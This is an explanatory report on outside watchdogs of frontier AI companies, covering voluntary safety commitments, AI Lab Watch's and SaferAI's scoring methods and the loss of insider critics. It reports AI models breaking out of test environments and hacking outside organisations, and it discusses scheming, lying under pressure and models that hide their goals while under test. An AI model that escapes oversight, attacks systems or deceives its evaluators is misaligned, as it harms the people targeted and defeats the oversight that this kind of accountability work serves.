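# Outside Watchdogs of Frontier AI Companies and the Loss of Insider Critics

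## What outside watchdogs and insider critics each contribute

An outside watchdog of the AI industry is a person or organisation that publicly tracks and judges how AI companies behave, without working for them or having privileged access to them. This report focuses on watchdogs of frontier AI companies (also called labs), which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known of these companies are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their watchdogs include AI Lab Watch, the ratings organisation SaferAI, the Future of Life Institute (through its AI Safety Index) and the Midas Project.

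Insider critics are current or former employees, board members or contractors who criticise a company using knowledge they gained there. Companies often want to hire the outsiders best able to judge whether they handle their technology safely. Those who take the job may do good safety work, but they can no longer speak freely about their employer. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, describes safety research moving out of universities and into the companies, or into non-profits close to them. From about 2022, as DeepMind and OpenAI turned to commercial products, both tightened control over what staff could publish. One former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously, recalled an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who read drafts mainly for how they would look. The same employee said that researchers avoided projects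 they did not expect to get cleared. This is one person's account, but it suggests that the review process kept some critical work from being started.

How far can watchdogs make up for the critics whom the labs have hired? The answer depends partly on what there is to check.

### The promises on record

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven companies, and nine more companies signed over the following year. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), signatories promised to red-team their models, which means deliberately attacking them to find harmful behaviour or dangerous abilities. They promised to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and that a thief could copy. They also promised a public report on each significant new model, covering safety tests, limitations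 and the results of adversarial testing. Companies usually do this with a system card (or model card), a document released with the model that describes its tests and safeguards. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) reported on the day of the announcement that some commitments called for third-party oversight, but nobody had settled who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

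Sixteen companies made a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, in which each company agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. Each also agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The companies promised to be publicly transparent about all this, except where openness would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, and each company alone decides when that exception applies.

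By December 2025, twelve companies had such a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Most of the frameworks work the same way. The company picks a threat, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, defines the level of ability at which the threat becomes serious, and tests its models for that ability. If a model reaches that level, the company must not release it until safeguards are in place. One of OpenAI's thresholds, for example, is a model giving novices meaningfully more help in creating known biological or chemical threats than the tools available in 2021 did. The frameworks vary a good deal in strictness. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting development in eight.

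Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Signatories of the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act commit to defining measurable risk tiers.

US federal policy has stayed voluntary, and part of it is secret. In August 2026 the leading companies agreed to a framework that lets the government review frontier models, but the public did not get to see it, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the advocacy group ARI and its allies asked the president to release it. Outsiders cannot hold a company to a framework they haven't seen. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, 2026, is by contrast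 public. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The signatories have since agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, but the auditors have no deadline to finish, Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

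### What an insider supplies

An insider critic brings four different things, and a given critic may have only one or two of them.

Most obviously, insider critics contribute private facts. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (The New York Times, September 2026) described emails in which two employees told executives that nobody was properly monitoring new models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. Months later, OpenAI models broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations. Outside watchdogs could not have learned of the email exchange from published documents.

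Insiders also develop technical judgement by working on unreleased systems. Someone who has worked with a model for months before launch has seen earlier versions fail and knows which tests the team trusts. But not all employees get this experience. The leading models are closed to nearly everyone outside their developers, and even some employees told Transformer that they had little more access than academics do.

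Insider and outside critics can also differ in their credibility with the press and legislators. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute some 25 years ago, has long argued from outside the labs that advanced AI could be catastrophic. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) recounts that lawmakers took notice when an Anthropic researcher resigned in 2026 with similarly dire warnings, after OpenAI's agents had hacked the software company Hugging Face. The resignation added weight to the warnings because the researcher had given up a job to deliver them.

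Insiders can also put pressure on colleagues. In July 2026, more than a thousand staff of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. The letter used the word "pacing", which an OpenAI employee had coined. A company can ignore a bad grade from an outside watchdog more easily than objections from the people who build its models, who can argue in meetings, refuse work or leave.

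Insiders who criticize their companies take a personal risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that whistleblowers generally have weaker legal protection in the private sector than in the public sector, and private companies build most frontier models. After OpenAI dismissed three safety staff in autumn 2026, for reasons the two sides dispute, the three warned of a chilling effect on their remaining colleagues.

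### What an outsider has to work with

Most of an outsider's evidence comes from published documents such as frameworks, system cards, research papers and blog posts. The fullest example of work based on them is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, in which Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

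Outsiders can also test released models, since anyone with an account can try to make a model misbehave. These tests cover the product as sold, with its safeguards on, and reveal little about the versions staff used internally before release. Outsiders can also send companies questionnaires, but the answers are self-reported. When MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories of the White House commitments how they had kept them, six replied. Court and corporate filings are more reliable, because false statements in them can bring legal penalties, but they cover what litigants and investors care about. Anthropic's draft prospectus for its stock market listing, for instance, warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu.

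That prospectus had leaked, and leaks are the remaining kind of evidence. They often contain the most damaging facts, but they usually come from insiders, so a watchdog that relies on them is bringing insider criticism to a wider public rather than replacing it. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks and press reports because they thought companies should control their own scores through what they choose to publish. This is fair to the companies, but it means a lab can raise its score by publishing more without changing what it does.

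### A promise to test before release

The first of the White House commitments is to red-team major new models, inside the company and with independent experts, before releasing them to the public. How much of this can an outsider verify?

The scope is open to interpretation. The July 2023 version covered models more powerful than any then on the market, while the September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. An outsider can quote either version, but has to argue about whether a particular release counts as "overall more powerful".

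A reader can easily check the system card to see whether the company reports any testing. Wang and colleagues looked for internal red-teaming, external red-teaming, and coverage of all the risks listed in the commitment. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for coverage. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may have run the tests without reporting them, and apart from the promised model reports, it had never committed to publishing proof.

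The order of testing and release is harder to establish, because release dates are public but a system card need not give the dates of the tests. External testers know when they got access and for how long, but their contracts may not let them say so. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four developers that had agreed to give the UK's AI Safety Institute access before release had not yet done so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). No company had disclosed this before Politico's report.

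Beyond this point, outsiders have almost no way to tell whether the company tested the version it later shipped, whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out everything the model could do, or whether a bad result would have delayed the launch. The OpenAI emails are relevant here. Testing did take place, but employees complained that nobody was properly monitoring the models during the tests. A system card could list those tests accurately without mentioning the complaint.

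### Whether one can stand in for the other

Those who think outsiders can largely fill the gap point first to independence. A watchdog holds no equity in the company, has signed no confidentiality agreement and owes its managers no loyalty. It can also compare sixteen companies, while an employee usually knows one or two. Outsiders have far more published material to examine than they used to. In late 2023, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues looked at six leading companies in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* and found that only Anthropic had published a policy for scaling up its models responsibly. Two years later, METR counted twelve such frameworks, and California law now requires them.

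The opposing view is that the decisive facts remain inside the companies. Security of model weights is the clearest case. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on it with Wang and colleagues, and the average was 17%. (The paper also prints 22.9%, which does not fit its company scores.) Nobody can tell from these scores whether the eleven have poor security or merely say little about it, and the researchers concede that full openness about security could weaken it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for audits for the same reason, since some properties are too sensitive to publish in full and someone with access has to check them. If that is right, more disclosure will reduce what outsiders can't verify but won't eliminate it. Disclosure also depends on having researchers outside the companies to read it, and David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer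 that many researchers feel they have to join industry to work on the best models.

Outsiders' independence has limits as well. A young researcher who hopes to work at a lab has a reason to criticise it gently. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs. Much of the field's money comes from a small circle of donors. The largest, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024 and is also the main funder of Transformer. The article's sources generally thought that people handled these ties in good faith.

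Both camps have a point, because they have different tasks in mind. Outsiders can establish quite well what a company has promised and whether it has published what it said it would, but they are poorly placed to judge whether a particular decision inside the company was sound. Watchdogs differ in how much they achieve on tasks that fall between these two, and four questions help to assess each watchdog.

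1. **What can it see?** This covers the kinds of evidence it uses, and which it refuses to use.
2. **How does it judge?** Small choices matter here. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues gave zero to two points on each of 42 practices and put Anthropic (82%) ahead of OpenAI (74%). Wang and colleagues, with a different standard and yes-or-no scores, had OpenAI slightly ahead. They also gave credit for any constructive step, even where other conduct pointed the opposite way. Meta got its point for protecting children through partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material. Two scorers working separately agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores.
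3. **Who pays for it, and who could silence it?** A funder, an employer, a company that grants access or a court could each do so.
4. **What changed because of it?** This is the hardest to answer. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the White House commitments had led companies to do anything they would not have done anyway. The best evidence they cite on the effect of ratings comes from an older index, Ranking Digital Rights, which has scored technology and telecoms companies since 2015. A study based on its internal documents and on interviews with companies and civil society groups found that it gave campaigners information they could use. That is an effect on the companies' critics, and a change in the companies' own conduct would need separate proof.

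## AI Lab Watch, one researcher's scorecard

AI Lab Watch was a website that scored frontier AI companies on what they were doing to prevent extreme risks from their models. Zach Stein-Perlman, a frequent writer on AI governance, launched it on April 30, 2024. He ran it alone, with no funding, no legal entity and no affiliation with any organisation.

He had first hoped the site would attract public attention, but a few weeks before the launch he decided it was not on course to do so. He told readers that a scorecard for the general public would need a credible organisation behind it, recognised experts doing the scoring, and criteria less focused on threats to human survival. He expected somebody else to build one soon. He launched his own version largely to learn from readers whether he should carry on.

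In 2025 Stein-Perlman replaced the first scorecard with a new one, written from scratch. He also wrote a newsletter, which ran to 20 issues, the last in September 2025, according to *AI Lab Watch*, an entry in Reletter's newsletter directory. After that he stopped maintaining the project. On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, he now lists the site under "previously" in his profile and gives no reason for stopping.

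### How the scores worked

Stein-Perlman listed actions an AI company could take to make its models safer and grouped them into seven categories. He looked for public evidence that each company was taking these actions and gave every company a percentage in each category. He then multiplied each percentage by the category's weight and added up the results. AI Lab Watch (2025) bases the weights on how important a subject currently is for safety and how much the criteria reveal about it. A vital subject could therefore get a modest weight if outsiders can see little of it.

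These were the scores on July 13, 2025, in per cent:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27 | 44 | 29 | 32 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Boosting safety research | 14 | 68 | 56 | 37 | 28 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Misuse prevention | 12 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
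| Preparation for extreme security | 12 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sharing information on risks | 8 | 35 | 13 | 32 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Planning | 6 | 14 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Weighted score** | 100 | 27 | 21 | 17 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Risk assessment covers tests of whether a model has dangerous abilities. A model schemes if it pretends to share its developer's aims while undermining safety measures to gain power. Companies earned credit for preparing to prevent or catch scheming, especially in models they use internally. In the research category, they earned credit for publishing safety work and giving outside researchers deep access to models. Misuse prevention concerns customers who reach a model through the company's API, which lets other software use the model. For planning, Stein-Perlman wanted companies to prepare for the possibility that dangerous abilities arrive soon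 and that safety turns out to be hard.

Anthropic's total works out like this:

(0.27 × 44) + (0.21 × 3) + (0.14 × 68) + (0.12 × 12) + (0.12 × 3) + (0.08 × 35) + (0.06 × 14) = 27.47

Risk assessment and research account for 21.4 of those points, more than three quarters. DeepMind scored higher than Anthropic on scheming, security and planning, which all concern preparation for more powerful models, but gained little because both companies scored so low on scheming and security.

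If all seven categories were weighted equally, no company's total would change by more than about two points, and the top three would stay in the same order. The lower ranks depend more on the weights. Meta gets most of its 5% from published research and xAI gets most of its 3% from sharing information, so the two would tie under equal weights.

No company scored above 5% for extreme security, and five of the seven scored zero. The standard required a company to be preparing to protect its model weights and code from the world's most capable hacking organisations by the time AI greatly speeds up research, so a company with good everyday security could still get a zero. A reader of the first version remarked that Google protects its assets better than OpenAI and Anthropic do. Stein-Perlman had the same impression, but he knew of no objective criteria that would capture it and could be checked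 from public information.

The companies' published plans gave Stein-Perlman better evidence. The think tank RAND has defined five levels of security for model weights, and only the fifth is meant to withstand the most capable states. In a 2025 issue of the newsletter that Reletter summarises, he found that the companies' policies provided for only the third or fourth level, even for powerful AI. He considered this very inadequate and doubted that the companies would follow even those policies. On planning, only DeepMind and Anthropic scored more than 1%.

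### What does 37% mean?

When Stein-Perlman announced the rewrite in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025), he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. A reader asked why it had so many numbers, then. He replied that they were much better than nothing and better than any substitute available at the time, and that a more cautious design would convey less. One of the site's designers added that the numbers let readers go straight to the categories where the companies differed most, instead of facing a huge amount of prose.

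Anders Lindström, another commenter in the same thread, liked the breakdown by company but thought it silly to give scores based on guesswork. He asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, but nobody in the thread answered him.

Anthropic's 27% is the share of the total possible credit, after weighting, that it earned for the actions on Stein-Perlman's list. It is not a probability that Anthropic's models are safe. Even 100% would not guarantee safety, because by his account the criteria are incomplete and some important things are hard to measure. He also called the weights and individual scores "largely judgment calls", so another careful scorer might have given Anthropic 35% for risk assessment instead of 44%. A disagreement like that would still leave Anthropic well ahead of Meta, but it might eliminate Meta's lead over xAI.

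Readers of the 2024 version objected that its deployment criteria penalised companies that published their model weights for anyone to download. A commenter from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that had co-sponsored a California AI safety bill, argued that open release was not clearly harmful at that stage. The commenter noted that Meta did weigh costs and benefits, and held back some image and video models because of the danger of deepfakes. A second reader, who had given feedback on the draft, at first thought this criticism mistaken but then agreed with it. This reader argued that a company should not lose points if it has an excellent policy for assessing risk and publishes a model's weights because the benefits outweigh the dangers.

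Stein-Perlman conceded that the criteria were flawed, but he didn't think fixing them would change any company's score at the time. The obvious fix was to give credit to companies with a credible plan to add safeguards once their models became dangerous, but the second reader pointed out that a company could then earn points merely by saying it would do something. The misuse category in the 2025 version covers only models offered through an API and calls for preparation to prevent catastrophic misuse "once models are capable of enabling catastrophic harm".

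The Center for AI Safety commenter also found the 2024 security scores suspicious, because large technology companies have had years to build defences that start-ups lack. The commenter thought the site focused too much on AI systems escaping human control to generate much social pressure.

### Reading the companies' test reports

Stein-Perlman also read system cards closely and built a second website about them, AI Safety Claims Analysis. In *I made a new safety scorecard* (2025), he called it almost the only analysis he knew of that covered the companies' tests for dangerous abilities. He summarized this work in June 2025 in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all published test results and concluded that certain models were not too dangerous, but he objected that they usually failed to explain how the results supported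 that conclusion.

The biology tests of OpenAI's model o3 show how much a reader can learn from a system card alone. OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, its threshold for high risk. The card includes results from four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI described the test as nearing saturation, the point at which it can no longer distinguish between strong models. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. These results do not rule out a dangerous ability and, if anything, point towards one. OpenAI did not explain in the card how test scores translate into real help for a novice, or state what result would have changed its mind.

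OpenAI may have had a good reason, not given in the card, for its conclusion. Its staff may have believed, for instance, that a model's answers to written questions are a poor guide to whether it can help someone succeed in a laboratory. Stein-Perlman could show that the published argument had a gap, but not that the conclusion was false. An employee who was present when OpenAI made the decision would know whether anyone had filled the gap.

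A reader can learn more by comparing several cards. Anthropic reported, without giving a figure, that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks used to test hacking ability. Sonnet 3.7 had passed two of the three, so Stein-Perlman could infer that Opus 4's performance was high. He also noticed that Anthropic had dropped a caveat. In its report on Sonnet 3.7, the company had said that one set of biology questions had become too easy to serve as evidence that a model was safe. In its report on Claude 4, it simply wrote that the models were below the threshold.

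His other main complaint concerned elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full abilities, for example by giving it suitable tools or several attempts. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. On part of a benchmark of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR had got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic noted that the two scores were not directly comparable, and Stein-Perlman accepted that there might be a good reason for the difference, but he wanted the company to explain it. DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then allowed the model multiple attempts and got about 0.72. Other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation and raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman agreed that Meta's model lacked dangerous hacking abilities, but he did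 not think Meta's tests had shown this.

Stein-Perlman called these examples cherry-picked, because the companies publish too little for a systematic study of elicitation. The examples show that companies sometimes underestimate their models badly, but a handful of cases can't prove his broader conclusion that reported abilities are in general substantially weaker than real ones. Later in 2025, other researchers published *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, which compares recent reports on chemical and biological tests with a reporting framework called STREAM. The paper also recommends more transparency where reporting remains limited.

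### From missing dangers to working safeguards

By the end of August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had changed their argument. They now accepted that their most powerful models might help extremists make biological weapons, and said that safeguards kept the risk down. Stein-Perlman published an analysis of the new claims on August 27. These claims hold only if a company stops people from misusing the model through its API and from stealing the weights, since a thief can easily disable the safeguards.

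Stein-Perlman was fairly positive about how two of the four companies handled API misuse. OpenAI and especially Anthropic had outlined how they use classifiers, separate programs that detect and block harmful outputs, and had published decent evidence that these were hard to get around. DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its safeguards. He found all the companies' assurances about theft inadequate. Anthropic claimed to be well protected against organised criminals, but its standard left out insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights. It had added this exception shortly before the standard took effect. Stein-Perlman presumed that Anthropic could not have met the old version, and he guessed that OpenAI's security was slightly above the second of RAND's five levels. Only someone with inside access could check either guess.

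He was much harsher about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. After xAI (2025) published its *Risk Management Framework* on August 20, he responded with *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025). To guard against loss of control, xAI committed to deploying a model only if it lied less than half the time on a test called MASK. The test compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to plain questions. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The reply counts as a lie if it differs from the model's answer without the role.

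Stein-Perlman thought a limit of 50% was far too lax, particularly because evasions and refusals don't count as lies. Grok 2, an older xAI model, lied in 63% of cases and was honest in only 14%. He also thought it was the wrong test, because MASK measures whether a model will lie when its instructions push it to, while the more serious danger is a model with hidden goals that behaves well under testing so that people will trust it. Such a test can't distinguish that model from an honest one, whatever the score. Anyone can check this criticism against the framework and the published test without inside information.

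Stein-Perlman also caught xAI changing its system card for Grok 4. The first version named the UK AI Security Institute as an outside tester. On August 21 or 22, xAI removed the name without announcing it and left the card's date at August 20. It kept the statement that third-party testing had shown Grok 4's hacking abilities to be below those of a human professional. Stein-Perlman said he did not know why xAI had removed the name. He also found that, about a week after xAI claimed to have safeguards in place, Grok 4 still complied when he asked it directly for instructions for making the nerve agent sarin. Some days later it no longer did.

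xAI had not replied when he reprinted the piece in his newsletter a week after posting it. The press did notice his next finding. At the end of September, The Information's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* (2025) reported that xAI had violated the new policy almost at once, with the release of a model called Grok Code Fast 1, and credited AI Lab Watch with pointing this out.

Some readers thought he was studying the wrong documents. One commenter, discussing xAI some weeks before it published its framework, argued that such documents were mostly powerless and often misleading, and that it mattered more whether a company lobbied for serious regulation. Stein-Perlman disagreed. He expected a company's own preparations to affect the danger more than its lobbying, and he thought poor reasoning about today's models was a sign of how the company would handle later warnings. His last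 newsletter, *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)*, was nevertheless about lobbying. It relied only on public information, although he had the impression that the companies opposed regulation even more strongly in private.

### Advice for people inside the labs

Outsiders can also inform insiders about the labs. Stein-Perlman's *Safety consultations for AI lab employees* offered confidential calls to anyone who worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft AI or Meta AI, or who had or expected a job offer from one of them. He would answer questions about what the labs were doing, what they had promised and how their policies compared. He argued that many people join a lab hoping to make it safer, but that labs have reasons to mislead their own staff as well as the public, and few employees have the time he had to follow the labs' actions, promises and policies.

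He also offered to put potential whistleblowers in touch with former lab employees, employment lawyers and people who could advise them on talking to the press. One reader supported the idea but asked for evidence that he could be trusted with secrets, since callers would be risking a lot. He replied that he couldn't really demonstrate it, and pointed to better-known people who could give advice on whistleblowing. Another reader vouched for him but noted that he probably had little experience with confidential information. He initially committed to the service for only a month and published no count of the calls.

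### A watchdog with a staff of one

Because Stein-Perlman worked alone, he could work quickly, and no funder or employer could ask him to soften his verdict on xAI. But he had no second scorer. Wang and colleagues used two, so they could report how often the two scorers agreed. AI Lab Watch could not do this, and its readers cannot tell how much the percentages depend on Stein-Perlman's own judgment. He did get suggestions on his articles from others, including Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher.

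When Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch, he asked for help finding an institution to host it. More than a year later, the site was still written in the first person and presented as his work. Some of his best findings, such as Anthropic's missing caveat and xAI's altered system card, depended on remembering what the company had published before. Someone had to keep the old versions and reread them, and AI Lab Watch had nobody else to do that when he moved on.

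Stein-Perlman stopped just as this kind of reading was about to gain legal force. His last newsletter came out the same month California's governor signed SB 53. Stein-Perlman now researches where donors concerned about the long-term future should give their money; he did not leave for a job at a lab. One of the groups he has recommended is another watchdog, the Midas Project, which he noted had a small funding gap and took no industry money.

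## SaferAI's ratings of published safety frameworks

SaferAI is a French non-profit that works on AI risk management and governance. Its founder, Siméon Campos, sits on its board and is a technical expert at ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC, which write international and European industrial standards, according to *Siméon Campos*, a profile on the OECD's AI site. Henry Papadatos, the managing director, led the work on the ratings. His OECD profile, *Henry Papadatos*, notes that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supports the ratings. Unlike AI Lab Watch, SaferAI has a small team, which now reads only each company's safety framework.

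### Four steps from older industries

The aviation and nuclear power industries have long managed catastrophic risks. In early 2025, SaferAI's staff adapted these industries' methods to AI and divided risk management into four parts.

1. **Risk identification.** The company looks for everything that could go wrong, including dangers nobody has listed yet, and traces how each could lead step by step to harm.
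2. **Risk analysis and evaluation.** The company decides how much risk it will accept, for example a chance of less than 1% a year of causing more than $500 million in economic damage. Nobody can read that off a model directly, so the company sets pairs of thresholds. If a model reaches a certain score on a hacking test, say, then attempts to trick it past its safeguards must succeed less than 1% of the time.
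3. **Risk treatment.** The company builds the safeguards and keeps checking that they work.
4. **Risk governance.** The company settles who makes the decisions, who can challenge them and who checks that staff follow the rules.

Aviation and nuclear power became safer largely by learning from accidents. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI's fullest account of its ratings, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue that AI companies may not get that chance, because some AI disasters could be irreversible and dangerous abilities may appear suddenly. They therefore want companies to write down their plans in advance. But an industry without a history of accidents also has little data for estimating probabilities.

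### The first two rounds

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024, based on companies' safety frameworks, system cards and research papers. It later rated only the frameworks, because including the other documents favoured large companies that publish a lot.

In the second round, in July 2025, Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. SaferAI rated none of them better than "weak". Anthropic and Google DeepMind had scored higher in 2024, and OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind for second place. The drop does not show that either company had become less careful, because the first round had counted safety research, and both companies publish a great deal of it.

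### How SaferAI scores a framework

The paper followed in December 2025 and covers the twelve companies that had published frameworks by October. Another six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had promised one at the Seoul summit but not published it. Alibaba and DeepSeek had never promised one. SaferAI gave these eight companies no score, so Mistral has no low score despite having no framework, while Cohere received 8% for a thin one.

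The raters scored each framework on 65 criteria, using a scale with seven steps:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0% | The company does not mention the subject |
| 10% | It barely acknowledges the subject |
| 25% | It gives limited, sparse information |
| 50% | It gives adequate information, with important gaps |
| 75% | It gives substantial detail, with minor gaps |
| 90% | It covers the subject comprehensively |
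| 100% | Its treatment is exemplary |

The steps are wider in the middle because the raters thought finer distinctions there would be unreliable. For a few criteria, a company can earn credit in either of two ways. For example, strong outside verification of its security measures can make up for a thin description of them.

One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed the scores and the reasons, and the group revised them until little disagreement remained. This is more checking than AI Lab Watch had, but the reviewers started from somebody else's scores, whereas Wang and colleagues had two people score separately and measured how often they agreed. SaferAI reports only that there was "minimal substantial disagreement". Three of the paper's four authors had helped write the risk management model behind the criteria, so they were grading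 companies against their own idea of good practice. SaferAI does publish every criterion and weight, along with its reasons for each score.

### From a sentence to a total

Under one criterion, SaferAI rates whether a company has defined, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each area of danger. Meta scored 75%. It lists "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent" for each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. Google DeepMind scored 10%. It ties its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without explaining how high or how severe. For the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, it calls its thresholds exploratory and sets no acceptable level of risk.

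This criterion makes up a third of the score for defining a risk tolerance. Defining a tolerance is 80% of setting one, setting one is 35% of risk analysis and evaluation, and each of the four dimensions is a quarter of the total. The criterion's share of the total is therefore:

1/3 × 0.80 × 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.023, or 2.3%

Meta's 75% on this criterion adds about 1.75 points to its total, and Google DeepMind's 10% adds 0.23. The difference accounts for roughly a point and a half of Meta's two-point lead, 22% to 20%.

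The rest of Meta's score builds up in the same way. Two companion criteria ask for a tolerance expressed in numbers, and Meta got 10% and 0% on them, which brings its average for defining a tolerance down to 28%. The raters found no process for choosing the tolerance, so Meta's score for setting one is 22%. It got 34% for turning the tolerance into thresholds and rules. Its score for the whole dimension is then:

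(0.35 × 22) + (0.65 × 34) = 29.8, or about 30%

The average of that 30% and Meta's other three dimension scores (23%, 20% and 15%) is 22%.

### Google DeepMind's low score

Google DeepMind does well on some of the harder technical items. It scored 75% for matching dangerous capability levels to RAND's security levels and justifying each match. It also beat Meta on risk treatment. But Campos said in July 2025 that Google made few solid commitments in its policies, despite some good safety research. SaferAI gives no credit for research outside the framework. AI Lab Watch did credit such research, and ranked Google DeepMind second.

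Google DeepMind also loosened its framework that September. The old version named three internal councils that would oversee it, while the new one refers only to an "appropriate governance function". The company kept a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI research but removed its example, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate. The new version also lets the company justify a release by pointing to the risks competitors are already taking. SaferAI lowered scores for all three changes, but Google DeepMind's total stayed at 20%, so it presumably gained points elsewhere.

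xAI had rewritten its own framework a month earlier. In February it had committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. In August it wrote only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. Its total slipped from 18% to 17%. Anyone can verify changes like these by laying the two versions side by side, and a fixed list of criteria makes them hard to miss.

### The twelve results

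These are the scores from the first version of the paper, in per cent:

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | **Total** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | **35** |
| OpenAI | 32 | 25 | 38 | 39 | **33** |
| G42 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 42 | **25** |
| Meta | 23 | 30 | 20 | 15 | **22** |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 18 | 27 | 12 | **20** |
| Microsoft | 7 | 13 | 28 | 27 | **19** |
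| Amazon | 11 | 16 | 23 | 22 | **18** |
| xAI | 22 | 21 | 5 | 19 | **17** |
| NVIDIA | 14 | 11 | 14 | 23 | **16** |
| Magic | 12 | 14 | 8 | 10 | **11** |
| Naver | 7 | 7 | 8 | 17 | **10** |
| Cohere | 7 | 5 | 12 | 7 | **8** |
| *Best score on every criterion* | 47 | 30 | 54 | 78 | **52** |

A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52%, so even Anthropic could improve a good deal without inventing anything. This is clearest for governance, where banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers and internal auditors. On analysis and evaluation, such a company would score only 30%, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods may not yet exist in that area.

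For example, no company scored above zero for stating its risk tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity. Two of the raters, Papadatos and Malcolm Murray, later co-wrote *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which sets out what researchers still need to settle before they can model AI risk rigorously in numbers. SaferAI is therefore marking companies down partly for failing to do something that its own staff consider unsolved. The effect on the totals is small, though, because the five criteria that expressly require numbers together carry about 8.6% of the weight.

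Other gaps are harder to excuse. Most of the companies scored zero for plans to search for dangers outside the known categories. Only Meta scored above 50%, with 75%, for committing to stop development if its safeguards fell short. All twelve companies scored zero for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report, which directly affects how far the public can rely on those evaluators.

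G42, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates, ranks third, although it is not usually counted among the developers of the most capable models. It promises annual external audits and has a management committee for AI risk, a criterion on which it scored 90% while ten of the other eleven companies scored 10% or less. Companies outside the leading five hold the top score on 24 of the 65 criteria. The leaders may have something to learn from them, but it is also easier for a company to promise strict controls on dangerous models if it is unlikely to build one soon, a possibility Stelling and colleagues also raise.

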